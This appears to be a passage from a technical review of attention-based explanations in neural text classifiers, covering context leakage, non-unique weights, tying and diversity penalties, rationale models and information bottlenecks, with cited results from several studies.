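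Pruthi and colleagues then removed the pronouns' hidden states from the average, and the LSTM still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly because it had carried the pronouns' information to other positions. A model with attention directly over word embeddings can't do this, and its accuracy fell to about 50%.

Before that removal, however, the embedding model had also learned to give the pronouns little attention. It stayed accurate by making their embeddings longer. A weight of 0.01 on a token score of 200 adds as much to the total as a weight of 0.5 on a score of 4. An important word can therefore receive little attention even without leakage or loss of information.

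Such heat maps can mislead people. Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students the predictions of models that classified people as physicians or surgeons and relied partly on gender. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the original heat maps, but none when they saw the manipulated ones. They rated the manipulated heat maps almost as trustworthy as the originals (2.67 out of 4, compared with 3.00).

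Even with the penalty, the LSTM could not move all the information it needed out of the penalized tokens. In a sentiment task, the researchers added a random Wikipedia sentence to each film review and penalized attention to the review. The LSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to about 61%. The penalty also encouraged these models to move information between tokens in a way that ordinary training does not, so they show only that recurrent encoders can do this. Serrano and Smith's models are better evidence of what such encoders usually do because they were trained without such a penalty.

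Leakage also limits how well a sparser heat map can show which input words the model uses. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) points out that even if only a few positions receive weight, the hidden states at those positions still depend on a range of input words.

### Several sufficient words

Texts often contain the same evidence more than once. Serrano and Smith note that a question about sport may mention it in several sentences, any of which would be enough to identify the topic. If a review contains both "dreadful" and "tedious", moving the weight from one to the other may leave the prediction unchanged even if the encoder adds no context. The heat maps before and after the move would then each accurately show some of the evidence, but not all of it.

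Wiegreffe and Pinter's results suggest that such repetition is common. Their context-free network reached an F1 score of 0.863 on IMDB with equal weights on all words, so it did not need to find one decisive word. But repetition can't be the whole explanation, because the predictions of Serrano and Smith's models without an encoder changed much sooner on the same texts.

The weights may also have been nearly equal before the shuffling, in which case shuffling them would change little. With a standard choice of starting values, Tutek and Šnajder's dot-product attention always converged to equal weights, and no modification changed the F1 score. They corrected this by using larger starting values. Jain and Wallace partly avoided the problem by reporting results by each text's largest weight, and they found small changes in the prediction even where that weight was high.

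An attention layer can also learn to favour meaningless words. Bibal and colleagues describe work by Bai and colleagues on what they call combinatorial shortcuts. If someone adds the same meaningless tokens to every text, the attention layer can learn to pick one of them for positive texts and another for negative ones. The tokens' representations then come to resemble those of words like "good" and "bad". The choice of token indicates the label, although the token itself contains no information about the text. Something similar might account for part of the attention on punctuation.

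### Weights that the output does not determine

Brunner and colleagues proved that attention weights in a transformer are not unique once a text is long enough. Each attention head outputs a weighted sum of value vectors, which have 64 components in BERT. To leave this sum unchanged, a change in the weights must satisfy 64 equations, one for each component, plus one more to keep the total weight at 1. A text of 128 tokens so has at least 63 independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting the head's output. Softmax weights are always above 0, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them positive.

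This proof holds whatever the hidden states contain, even if every state identifies its own word perfectly, so the existence of alternative weights is not evidence that a network has discarded anything. The alternatives may also be very close to the original weights, because a step has to stop when any weight reaches 0. If one token already has nearly all the attention, the weights can change only slightly before that happens.

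For an LSTM classifier with 300-component states, the same argument guarantees alternative weights that preserve the whole averaged vector only in texts of more than 301 words. Preserving only the score is much easier, because the weights must satisfy two equations instead of 301. By either standard, the anemia records allow the most freedom, yet shuffling changed the predictions most there. Non-uniqueness helps explain why a deliberate search can find alternative weights, but not why random shuffling often makes so little difference, since a random change is unlikely to satisfy the equations.

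Brunner and colleagues also suggest a partial remedy for transformers, which they call effective attention. They subtract the part of the weights that has no effect on the head's output and examine what is left. For texts of fewer than 64 tokens, the effective weights were the same as the raw weights, and the correlation between the two fell as texts got longer. In BERT's middle layers, the raw weights peak at the token that separates sentences. The effective weights do not, so the peak had no effect on the output.

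### Redundancy in fine-tuned transformers

BERT's final hidden states are also largely interchangeable after fine-tuning. In *PoWER-BERT*, Goyal, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT on a two-label version of SST, and it reached 92.43% accuracy when predicting from the classification token. When they used other positions instead, accuracy fell by only 1.2% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.23% across positions, so nearly every position contained enough information to predict the label.

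Goyal and colleagues attribute this to a gradual diffusion of information, because the average cosine similarity between the states in a text rose from layer to layer. They used this to make BERT faster by removing more states at each layer. In one configuration, a text starts with 128 positions and keeps 80 after the first layer, 40 after the sixth and 3 after the last. The method made BERT up to 4.5 times faster on a range of language tasks while losing less than 1% of its accuracy. It made ALBERT, a highly compressed version of BERT, up to 6.8 times faster, also with a loss of less than 1%.

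Goyal and colleagues chose which states to keep by adding up the attention that each position received from all the others, over all 12 heads. They checked this measure by removing one state at a time and comparing the new predictions with the original ones. Removing states that received more attention changed the predictions more often, especially in the early layers, so attention gives some indication of influence in BERT. But part of this result may be trivial. SST sentences are short, so most of the 128 positions must have held padding, which should receive little attention and have little influence.

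Shuffling attention weights does more harm in BERT than in an LSTM classifier. Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the weights in a growing number of layers of a fine-tuned BERT model, and performance fell substantially even on single-text classification. This is compatible with redundant final states, because BERT uses attention to build its hidden states, and shuffling the early layers gives each position the wrong context before information about the label has spread. Shuffling only the last layer's weights would be closer to Jain and Wallace's test.

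Redundancy in BERT also doesn't seem to depend on discarding tokens. After fine-tuning BERT on SST, Kao and colleagues could still decode tokens from all but the last few layers about as well as before.

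## Training classifiers to keep words or to select them explicitly

If classifiers lose words because the loss doesn't reward keeping them, adding such a reward should make their attention weights matter more. Tutek and Šnajder tested this by changing their LSTM classifier in four ways. Let e_t be the embedding of the word at position t, and let r_t be the LSTM's output at that position, which in the plain classifier is the hidden state h_t.

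Concatenation: h_t = [r_t; e_t]

Residual connection: h_t = r_t + e_t

Tying: loss = classification loss + (δ/T) Σ ‖h_t − e_t‖²

Masked-word objective: loss = classification loss + η × masked-word loss

Concatenation and the residual connection put the embedding directly into the hidden state. Tying penalizes the squared distance between the embedding and the hidden state, averaged over the words of the text. The masked-word objective is BERT's pretraining task, and the same LSTM predicts the masked words. The prediction layer reuses the embedding matrix and stays frozen, because training it freely might let the LSTM predict the words without retaining its input.

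The table gives each model's F1 score in percent, followed by the points it lost when equal weights replaced its attention weights. All the models use additive attention.

| Dataset | Plain | Concatenated | Tied | Masked-word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 / 2.8 | 83.7 / 1.9 | 83.5 / 7.0 | 82.8 / 5.9 |
| AG News | 95.9 / 2.3 | 95.9 / 1.5 | 95.0 / 3.3 | 95.2 / 1.5 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 / 9.8 | 91.3 / 25.0 | 91.4 / 39.7 | 91.5 / 76.3 |
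| IMDB | 88.3 / 10.0 | 88.3 / 10.2 | 87.1 / 56.2 | 87.5 / 22.8 |
| Anemia | 92.4 / 21.6 | 92.8 / 19.3 | 91.3 / 31.4 | 89.7 / 35.0 |

Tying made the predictions more dependent on the attention weights in every dataset. On IMDB, equal weights lowered the plain model's score by 10.0 points and the tied model's by 56.2, while tying itself lowered the F1 score by only 1.2. The masked-word objective had this effect less reliably. With dot-product attention on IMDB, equal weights lowered that model's score slightly less than the plain model's (15.3 points against 18.6).

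F1 probably exaggerates some of these losses. It is calculated for the positive class here, so it falls to 0 when a classifier labels every text negative. With equal weights, the tied model's F1 on IMDB is 30.9, below the 50 that random guessing gives when half the reviews are positive. But a classifier with no false positives would get this F1 by finding 18% of the positive reviews, and it would still label 59% of all reviews correctly. Equal weights seem to have pushed most reviews to the negative side of the boundary, perhaps without changing the order of their scores much. If they had pushed every review to the positive side, F1 would have been about 67 and the loss only 20 points.

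### Why keeping the word is not enough

Adding the embedding preserves the word best. The residual model had the highest mutual information scores on every dataset except IMDB, where tying scored slightly higher. Yet on IMDB its average single-token probability, the probability of the correct label when one position gets all the attention, was 0.609, close to the plain model's 0.625, while the tied model's was 0.533. Tutek and Šnajder omit the residual model's attention results for lack of space, but they describe them as consistently comparable to those for concatenation, which made little difference on four of the five datasets in the table.

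The score decomposition explains how this can happen. In the concatenated model, the output layer's vector has a part w_r for the LSTM's output and a part w_e for the embedding, so the score of a single token is

z_t = w_r · r_t + w_e · e_t + b′

Training can leave w_e close to 0, and the model then behaves like the plain classifier. In a favourable review, the token score for "film" might get 3 from the LSTM's output and 0 from the embedding. A probe could identify "film" perfectly from this hidden state, but the high score would come from the rest of the review.

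Adding the embedding did help on 20 Newsgroups. The residual model's single-token probability fell from 0.811 to 0.551, and making the weights equal lost the concatenated model 25.0 points, up from 9.8. The weights therefore seem to matter more when the label can no longer be read at most positions, whether or not the words can be read there.

Tying also limits how much of the label can reach those positions. Suppose that training could move each hidden state freely. The penalty pulls the state towards its embedding, while the classification loss pushes it along the output vector w in proportion to its attention weight. For a single text, the two forces balance when

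h_t − e_t = (T α_t / 2δ)(y − ŷ) w

With δ = 10, a word with the average weight of 1/T can move by at most a twentieth of w, and a word with ten times that weight can move ten times as far. A real LSTM can't move its states independently, but the calculation shows that tying most strongly restricts neutral words that get little attention. If tying keeps every state within ε of its embedding, it also guarantees that each token score is within ε‖w‖ of w · e_t + b′, which is the same for that word in every text.

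The drawback of this guarantee is that at ε = 0 the classifier uses no context, so it can't represent how "not" changes the meaning of "good". The guarantee also requires the embeddings to stay fixed, as in the experiments in Tutek's thesis, because otherwise training could satisfy the penalty by moving the embeddings towards the states.

The masked-word objective restricts context much less. To predict a hidden word, the state at its position has to use the surrounding words, so the objective encourages one kind of context leakage while also rewarding information about words. This may be why its effects are so uneven.

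### Deeper networks and the 2022 follow-up

Tutek and Šnajder also tested the modified models with extra LSTM layers, which make the plain classifier less sensitive to its attention weights. The table shows how many F1 points each model lost on IMDB when its attention weights were shuffled.

| LSTM layers | Plain | Concatenated | Tied | Masked-word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 43.3 | 26.5 |
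| 2 | 3.8 | 9.1 | 41.1 | 21.7 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 7.8 | 21.3 | 84.5 |

The masked-word model's jump at three layers is one reason to treat these results as preliminary. With equal weights, that model's F1 fell to exactly 0, meaning it labeled no positive reviews correctly. Concatenation helps more in deep networks than in shallow ones, perhaps because the embedding then bypasses more layers of mixing. On 20 Newsgroups with three layers, shuffling did not lower the plain model's score but lowered the concatenated model's by 35.7 points.

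Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Toward Practical Usage of the Attention Mechanism as a Tool for Interpretability*, extended the experiments to more recurrent architectures. On average, altering the weights lowered F1, which ranges from 0 to 1, by 0.14 more with tying than without it. Tying also raised the Brier score of the altered models by 0.07. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the label, so it reflects a loss of confidence even if the predicted label stays the same. A model that always predicts 0.5 scores 0.25, so 0.07 is a moderate change.

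Tutek's thesis, which covers the same work, also measures how much attention goes to words in a list of 6,800 positive and negative opinion words. Its figures imply that the squared-distance penalty raised this share from about 26% to about 46% on IMDB, and from 25% to 38% on SST. Concatenation also raised it, to 38% on IMDB and 34% on SST. But concatenation had done little in the original LSTM to make predictions depend on the weights, so a heat map can become more plausible without the weights becoming much more important to the predictions.

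### Making hidden states less alike

Mohankumar and colleagues tried to reduce the similarity between hidden states instead of tying them to words. Their orthogonal LSTM first computes an ordinary state ĥ_t. It then subtracts the component of ĥ_t that points along m_t, the sum of all the earlier states:

h_t = ĥ_t − (ĥ_t · m_t / m_t · m_t) m_t

If m_t is (4, 0) and ĥ_t is (3, 1), the new state is (0, 1). A state can't simply repeat the general impression that earlier states have built up. Unfortunately, the same rule weakens a second "dreadful" if its state points in the same direction as the first.

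Their diversity LSTM is more flexible. It keeps the ordinary architecture and adds a conicity penalty to the loss:

loss = −p(y) + λ conicity(H)

Here p(y) is the probability of the correct label, H is the set of hidden states, and λ is 0.5 for most datasets. The penalty reduced conicity by 71% to 93%. The table compares accuracy in percent. Its last column shows a network that processes each word without context.

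| Dataset | Ordinary LSTM | Diversity | Orthogonal | No context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 81.79 | 79.95 | 80.05 | 80.05 |
| IMDB | 89.49 | 88.54 | 88.71 | 88.29 |
| Yelp | 95.60 | 95.40 | 96.00 | 92.85 |
| Anemia | 88.54 | 90.09 | 90.17 | 88.27 |
| Diabetes | 92.31 | 91.99 | 87.05 | 85.39 |
| CNN questions | 63.07 | 58.19 | 54.30 | 37.40 |

Mohankumar and colleagues describe the two modified networks' accuracy as comparable to the ordinary LSTM's, which is fair for most of the datasets. But on SST, neither modified network did better than the network without context, so the changes had removed the benefit of processing the words in order.

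Shuffling the attention weights changed the modified networks' predictions much more than those of the unmodified networks, and removing states in order of attention usually changed the predicted label sooner. On Yelp, attention to punctuation fell from 28.6% to 3.1% in the diversity LSTM. On IMDB, attention to the words sufficient to predict the label rose from 47.2% to 76.1%, even though they made up less of the text. The result on Amazon reviews was less clear because attention to these words rose from 34.6% to 39.6%, but their share of the text grew proportionally more, from 16.2% to 24.0%.

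Annotators preferred the diversity LSTM's heat maps for 72.3% of Yelp reviews and 99.0% of the simplest bAbI questions. They had to choose the map that better explained the prediction, but they could judge only which one looked more sensible, so Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to using human judgement to test faithfulness applies here.

### Sensitivity is not faithfulness

Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that if a prediction stays the same when the attention weights are changed, that doesn't necessarily make the original weights a bad explanation. Tutek and Šnajder agree that such robustness isn't necessarily a fault, but they count fragility, where changing the weights changes the prediction, in favour of interpretability because it leaves fewer alternative explanations. A stronger objection to their view is that a model can be fragile even when its weights carry no information about the words.

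Suppose an encoder gives 11 of a text's 21 positions the state v and the other 10 the state −v, regardless of which words are there. The average state is v/21, so the conicity is 1/21, or about 0.05. If v favours the positive label, moving attention from one group to the other reverses the prediction. This encoder would do well on both the conicity and shuffling tests, though no state would identify its word. Mohankumar and colleagues' other tests make such an extreme case unlikely in their networks, but low conicity doesn't rule it out.

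Deleting words from the input is a more direct test because it also removes their influence on other positions. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, used this test for a different remedy. They multiply each weighted state by a number s that depends only on the word, not on its context:

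c = Σ α_t s(x_t) h_t

Here x_t is the word at position t, and c replaces the weighted average. In the simplest version, the network learns one number u for each word in the vocabulary, and s is u times the sum of the components of the word's embedding. If s is close to 0 for "film", the output layer receives almost nothing from that position, even if the hidden state there contains the sentiment of the whole review. This blocks the effect of leakage at neutral words without trying to prevent the leakage in the encoder.

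They ranked words in several ways, including by raw attention and by attention times its gradient, and deleted words from the top until the prediction changed. When ranking by raw attention in the LSTM, they had to delete 56% of the words without scaling and 48% with it. When ranking by attention times gradient, scaling reduced this from 44% to 20%. In the anemia records, with the same ranking, they had to delete 44 words on average with scaling, compared with 220 without it. F1 scores stayed about the same.

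The formula explains the gap between the two rankings. Each position contributes α_t s(x_t)(w · h_t) to the total score, and multiplying the attention weight by its gradient gives this term, up to a factor common to all positions. Raw attention leaves out both s and w · h_t. Scaling made raw attention worse at finding the single most important word in the LSTM, as deleting the top-ranked word changed 6.2% of predictions without scaling and 4.8% with it. When words were ranked by attention times gradient, scaling raised the figure from 8.3% to 12.8%. Scaling therefore improves attention times gradient as an explanation, but it doesn't make the usual heat map of raw attention reliable.

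Tutek and Šnajder did not apply this deletion test to the tied model, so their evidence that its weights are faithful is indirect. There is more reason to think the weights are faithful in a tied model than in one that is merely sensitive, because the tied model's states stay near known embeddings. However, the distances would have to be measured to confirm that they are small.

### Training the weights to look right

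Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, aimed to make attention weights more plausible as explanations. They added a term for the attention weights to the classification loss and tried three versions of it. The first penalizes the entropy of the weights, which concentrates attention on fewer words. The second rewards agreement with words that human annotators highlighted. The third replaces the annotations with a rule of thumb that favours nouns, verbs and adjectives.

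All three could make the maps more plausible in a bidirectional LSTM, though the rule of thumb had little effect on hate speech, where whether a word is hateful depends on context. When the entropy penalty was too strong, the map for two sentences about children on a rug highlighted only "with" in one sentence and "rug" in the other, and the F-score on that dataset fell from 0.815 to about 0.793.

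None of these terms limits what the hidden states contain. A network can learn to put its attention on "dreadful", as the annotators did, while the state at that position summarises the whole review. Nguyen and colleagues compared networks with one, three and five LSTM layers and found that deeper ones had less plausible attention maps whichever method they used. They suggest that the extra layers suppress the information that lets attention distinguish one token from another. Context leakage could also make the maps less plausible, even if that information survives.

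### Information bottlenecks

The remedies so far are meant to keep more information in each state. The opposite approach limits what can pass through the network and records what gets through. A variational bottleneck does this by adding noise and penalizing an upper bound on the information that remains.

Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, placed such a bottleneck inside a fine-tuned BERT classifier. They replace each component x of the hidden states at one layer with

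t = μ x + (1 − μ) ε

Here ε is random noise with the same mean and variance as x, and μ lies between 0 (only noise) and 1 (no noise). For each text, they search for the values of μ that minimise the cross-entropy plus β times the information bound. For a component one standard deviation from its mean, the bound is 0 nats at μ = 0, 0.44 nats at μ = 0.5 and 2.2 nats at μ = 0.9. A token's importance score is the sum of the bounds for all components at its position.

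Jiang and colleagues tested the scores by deleting the 11% of tokens that scored highest and running the original classifier, without the noise. On IMDB, the probability of the target class fell by 0.229. It fell by 0.090 when integrated gradients chose the tokens and by 0.038 when LIME did (both are widely used explanation methods), and by 0.011 when tokens were deleted at random. On AG News, the bottleneck did worse than both methods, with a fall of 0.029 compared with 0.036 for integrated gradients and 0.033 for LIME.

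The bound applies to information from the hidden states rather than from the words themselves. In the main test, the bottleneck came after layer 9, where the states already contain much context. A high score for "film" therefore means that the network needs the state at that position, possibly because it contains information about "dreadful" elsewhere in the text. An earlier bottleneck reduces this problem, and a bottleneck after layer 1 was among the most effective on IMDB.

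An attention layer can be a stricter bottleneck if it sets some weights to exactly 0, which softmax never does. Patel, Konam and Selvaraj (2020), in *Weakly Supervised Medication Regimen Extraction from Medical Conversations*, trained a classifier on excerpts from doctors' conversations with patients to identify how often and in what form a patient should take a drug. They then extracted the phrases with high attention weights. They replaced softmax with fusedmax, which tends to select unbroken phrases because it penalizes differences between neighbouring weights. Fusedmax and a more elaborate scoring network together improved the overlap with human-marked phrases by 10 points.

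A word whose position has a weight of 0 can still affect the prediction, although its state adds nothing to the average. The frozen BERT that produces the states has already mixed information between words, so a neighbour's state can carry information about the excluded word. The scoring network also takes the whole excerpt as input, so the excluded word can change which positions are selected.

### Predicting from selected words only

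A rationale model selects words before the classifier processes them. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) describes the original two-step design, which Lei and colleagues introduced in 2016. One network reads the full text and selects a subset of words, the rationale, and a second network predicts the label from the rationale alone. Mohankumar and colleagues trained their word selector with the reward

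R = p(y | Z) − α‖Z‖

Z is the set of selected words, ‖Z‖ is the number of words in it, and α here is the penalty for each extra word, not an attention weight. Leaving out a word raises the reward if that word adds less than α to the probability of the correct label.

This design prevents context leakage from unselected words into the classifier's hidden states, because the classifier never receives those words. This holds however much its encoder mixes the selected words. But the design doesn't show which of the selected words mattered, so a long rationale explains little.

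The selector can also encode the label in its choice of word. Suppose it may keep one word per review, and it picks "the" from every positive review and "a" from every negative one. The classifier can then label every review correctly, and its output does depend on the selected word. But that word is useless as an explanation, because it doesn't show which words, such as "dreadful", the selector used to determine the label.

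One safeguard is to require comprehensiveness, meaning that nobody should be able to infer the label from the words left out. The code fails this test because "dreadful" is still among those words. Some rationale models enforce the requirement by training another predictor on the unselected words. But when a review repeats its criticism, this pushes the selector to include every complaint, which conflicts with the aim of a short rationale. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that selecting words this way trades accuracy for sparsity, because the predictor can't see the full context.

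A rationale may be sufficient for a model's prediction even when that prediction is wrong. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) measured the impact of the context around each rationale. BERT and GPT-Neo tended to be right more often on texts where the context had a greater impact, while ModernBERT showed no correlation. These results suggest that a low impact does not mean the rationale is informative.

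### Metering attention itself

In a transformer, information moves between positions only through attention, so a limit there acts directly on context leakage. Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, built such a limit into a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and treats them much like the tokens of a text. The network has 12 layers with three attention heads each. Every head has its own bottleneck, which turns the update for a patch into a noisy code before the network adds it to the patch's state. The training loss is

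loss = classification loss + β Σ KL(q ‖ p)

Here q is the distribution of the code for a given update, and p is a fixed standard Gaussian that doesn't depend on the image. The sum runs over all updates. If q equals p, the code contains no information about the other patches. Otherwise the average KL divergence, a measure of how far q is from p, is an upper bound on the information the code transmits.

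Without attention, the network classified 69.2% of images correctly among 100 classes, and the unmodified transformer reached 78.2%. Letting attention carry about one nat of information for every ten patches raised accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points, and about one nat per patch added roughly 2 more. At β = 10, only one head remained active. It seemed to detect whether a patch recurred elsewhere in the image. Murphy checked this by pasting in copies of a patch, and the head's signal shifted further as the number of copies increased.

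In a text classifier, the same bound could limit how much information about the label each position receives from other words. A label that is equally likely to be positive or negative carries 0.69 nats of information. If a position receives at most 0.1 nats from elsewhere, and its own word says nothing about the label, then predictions from its state can be correct at most 72% of the time. Neither tying nor low conicity sets such a limit.

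The limit has to be strict at each position, because small amounts add up. Murphy's images have 196 patches, so an average of 0.1 nats per patch is about 20 nats per image, while identifying one of 100 classes takes only 4.6. The network could concentrate those 20 nats on a few patches, giving them enough information to identify the class. The bottlenecks also don't stop the layers between the attention steps from discarding a patch's own information. The networks are easiest to interpret where the limit reduces accuracy the most. At β = 0.01, all 36 heads were active and most patches received a substantial update.
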